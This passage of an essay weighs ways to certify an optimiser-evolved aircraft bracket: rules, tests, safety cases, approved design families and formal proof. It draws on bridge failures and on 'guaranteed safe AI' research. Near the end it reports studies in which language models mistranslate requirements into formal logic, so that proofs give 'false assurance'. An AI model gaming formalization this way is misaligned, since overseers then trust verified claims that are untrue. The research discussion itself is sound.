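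However, a search can exploit the wording of a constraint, as it did with the widely spaced supports. It will also reject good designs for reasons that may no longer apply. Engineers can reduce both problems by writing constraints that capture a rule's purpose as well as its wording. For example, they could limit the ratio of wall thickness to support spacing, just as a minimum stiffness in every direction can replace the 10% rule in laminates. They can do this only when they know the rule's purpose.

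### Judge the part by tests alone

A test doesn't depend on a theory of why a part works or on how the designer found it. The evolved antenna on ST5 qualified through testing. It may seem unfair to require more of an odd-looking bracket than of a conventional one if it carries all the same loads.

The Passerelle Solferino footbridge in Paris shows the weakness of this approach. According to Petroski, 150 people danced on it before it opened, to a beat designed to reveal unwanted vibration. The bridge swayed on opening day and had to close. People push sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their downward footfalls. When the deck began to move, they fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The dancers evidently hadn't reproduced this feedback.

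Conditions can also change after a test. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. They suggest that its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but might rise if other drivers started to behave more aggressively around such cars. The one-in-a-million estimate is itself generous, since a million miles without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 330,000 miles.

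Defenders of testing can answer that a bracket has a simpler environment than a car, and that inspections can catch what tests miss. This answer is good when hazards develop slowly and visibly, but testers still need some idea of how the part could fail before they can decide what to test or where to inspect.

### Require a safety case

In a safety case, the applicant sets out claims about safety, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. The main claim for F might be that it will hold the pump for its whole service life. The company would support that claim with separate arguments about overload, fatigue, buckling and corrosion, and would also argue that it has left out no important hazard.

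Rushby thinks a safety case can provide stronger assurance than a standard, at lower cost, because engineers can fit it to the particular system. A safety case also leaves more room for new designs. A reviewer can see the gaps in a written argument, but the 2.0 mm clause has no written argument to review.

But the people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. Rushby adds that a standard may have stronger collective support than a single company's argument. A certifier could require review by outside engineers whose job is to find faults, as Merrison's committee did for bridge designs. These reviewers would help catch errors that an expert can recognise, but they might never have seen a bracket like F.

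### Whether anyone has to understand the design

A safety case normally explains why the design works. This explanation may be the hardest thing to supply for an evolved part, and engineers haven't always supplied it for other designs. By 2004, they had built many cable-stayed bridges without fully understanding why the cables vibrated. On the Dongting Lake Bridge in China, cables 10 inches thick swung by as much as 4 feet, and engineers controlled the motion with dampers. Petroski worried that the gap in knowledge could lead to an accident, but Brady reported some years later that no cable-stayed bridge had failed in the way Petroski feared.

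The designers of the Dee Bridge thought the wrought-iron ties strengthened its girders, but the ties added compression and bending. An inspector who demanded an explanation of the design would have received one that was plausible but wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues put more trust in theory. They report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper understanding later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Theory probably helped, but materials, inspection and workmanship may have improved too, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from theory.

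The best reason to ask for an explanation is that it can show where a design will stop working. Sibly and Walker concluded that engineers had forgotten the basis of their methods, and with it the limits of their validity. If the company knows that F's wall is safe because its supports are 45 mm apart, it also knows that a later engineer must not move them, which it couldn't learn from a record of successful tests.

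Engineers usually explain an evolved part after the search, when they already know which design they have to defend. The more easily they could have explained a bad design, the more likely their explanation is to be rationalisation rather than evidence.

A certifier could measure how well engineers' explanations distinguish safe designs from unsafe ones. Suppose engineers receive ten sound brackets and ten secretly weakened ones, and must explain why each is safe. If they produce convincing explanations for nine of the sound brackets and eight of the weakened ones, a convincing explanation raises the chance that a bracket is sound from 50% to only about 53%.

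An explanation is worth more if it predicts something new. Suppose the engineers claim that F's tall rib carries nearly all the bending. The peak bending stress in a rectangular rib is inversely proportional to the square of its height, so trimming the rib from 20 to 18 mm should raise that stress by 23%. They can test this by trimming a spare bracket and measuring the strain. Suppose the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and the rise would occur 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it isn't. Seeing the rise increases the claim's chance of being true to 75%, and not seeing it lowers that chance to about 13%.

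So it seems reasonable to demand an explanation when it identifies limits and survives a test like this. Demanding one for every dimension would exclude the ACAS X collision tables, whose individual entries nobody can easily explain, and would reward teams that are good at telling stories. But the dampers on the cable-stayed bridges should only partly reassure the company, because engineers could see the cables moving, while corrosion inside a bracket may give no such warning.

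### Approve a family of designs

An authority could approve a set of limits once and accept any design within them, much as the US nuclear regulator approves methods for checking fuel patterns. A company might ask for approval of all brackets with walls of 1.8 to 3.0 mm, ribs of 8 to 20 mm and holes of 20 to 30 mm. After testing a representative set of brackets, it could run new searches within those ranges without making a new case for approval each time. The Merrison rules worked similarly for box girders, since the committee found no reason to doubt bridges that conformed to them.

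The difficulty is deciding which quantities to limit. The Tacoma Narrows and George Washington bridges had similar ratios of span to deck depth, so an approval based on that ratio might have covered both. But the Tacoma Narrows span was 72 times the deck's width, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge. An optimiser is especially likely to find designs that meet every stated limit but are extreme in a quantity that was left unlimited.

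Testing the extremes helps when a design has few dimensions. The bracket's three ranges give eight combinations of highest and lowest values, and a company could build and break a bracket for each. A branching bracket described by 20 dimensions has 1,048,576 combinations, too many to test this way. The authority could limit the family to small changes from tested designs, which would make the approval more trustworthy but rule out the unusual shapes that made the search attractive.

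### Prove the design safe in a model

The most ambitious answer comes from research on AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues give the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a group of approaches with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

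They have AI systems in mind, but a bracket makes a simple example. Suppose the world model says that stress is proportional to load and that the pump pulls with at most 10 kN, in any direction from straight down to straight sideways. At one point in a thin strut, the full load produces 230 MPa when it acts downwards and 120 MPa when it acts sideways. At an angle θ from the vertical, the stress is

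230 cos θ + 120 sin θ.

The specification allows up to 250 MPa. The strut passes at 0° (230 MPa), 45° (247 MPa) and 90° (120 MPa), so a search that checked only those angles would accept it. But the highest stress over all angles is √(230² + 120²), or 259 MPa, at about 28°, so the verifier would reject the strut. If the stress at 90° were 90 MPa instead, the maximum would be 247 MPa, and the verifier could prove that the strut meets the limit at every angle, which no number of separate tests could do.

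The proof is equally valid whether a person, a gradient method or an evolutionary search designed the strut. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a guarantee about an AI system would hold even if nobody could interpret the system. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people could require safety proofs even from AI systems they can't understand, because checking a proof takes little computation and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it.

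*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that formal verification only moves the problem, because even a valid proof relies on a world model that somebody now has to show matches reality. The record of bridge failures supports this objection. The engineer Scheer, quoted by Happy Pontist (2010) in *Failed Bridges*, found hardly any structural failure that "more detailed calculation" could have prevented. He attributed failures to gross rashness or to possibilities that nobody had considered in the calculations.

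Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also propose including uncertainty about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a design proven safe in it will be safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a bracket that has to last 60,000 flights, with each flight counted as a step, an ε of one in a million gives 94%. To reach 99%, ε would have to be about one in 6 million. Somebody still has to justify ε, and an engineer who has never thought of corrosion will set it too low.

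The specification can be wrong too, as it can for a circuit. Rushby calls software correct if it meets its written requirements, and perfect if it meets the requirements its engineers should have written. He reports that most software errors come from incorrect requirements. A proof that every wall of a bracket is at least 2.0 mm thick would show only that the bracket is correct in this sense, and its supports could still be too far apart.

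Later research has found a similar problem when language models translate requirements into formal logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that these translations usually follow the formal grammar but often get the meaning wrong, which can give "false assurance". *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 reasoning problems and warns that a formal system can guarantee a valid proof but not a faithful translation. For example, a model might translate "the wall must not corrode through in service" as "the wall is at least 2.0 mm thick on delivery", and the verifier could then prove that the wall is thick enough on delivery without establishing that it will not corrode through in service.

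The approach is still at an early stage for physical systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as a research direction but notes that suitable world models are hard to build. The British research agency ARIA set up a programme to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) described broadening part of the programme from the control of physical systems to a toolkit for other areas, including software and hardware verification. Proof already works well for comparing circuits, but proving that metal will survive years of damp air requires a corrosion model that engineers have reason to trust.

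### What each answer would demand of bracket F

| Answer | What the company would have to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the search | Restore the 2.0 mm limit, add a limit on support spacing, and accept a bracket like E | The bracket obeys both limits but defeats a purpose nobody knows |
| Tests alone | Freeze F, then test its strength and fatigue life, including in damp and salty air | The tests leave out a condition that occurs in service |
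| Safety case | Argue that F resists each hazard, test the explanation of its thin wall, and pay for an outside review | The authors and reviewers overlook the same hazard |
| Approved family | Define limits for every important dimension, test brackets across the ranges, and show that F lies inside | An important dimension has no limit |
| Formal proof | State a model of loads, material and corrosion, justify it with measurements, and have the proof checked independently | The model or the specification is wrong |

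Only the first answer might protect the aircraft from a hazard that everyone has forgotten, because the company would keep the clause without knowing its purpose. It protects the aircraft only if E is similar enough to the brackets that gave engineers confidence in the clause. The other four could justify flying F, but each requires the company to work out what a thin wall might do over decades of service. That is a lot of work to save 28 g, though it might be worthwhile if the same evidence supported thousands of brackets or a much larger weight saving.
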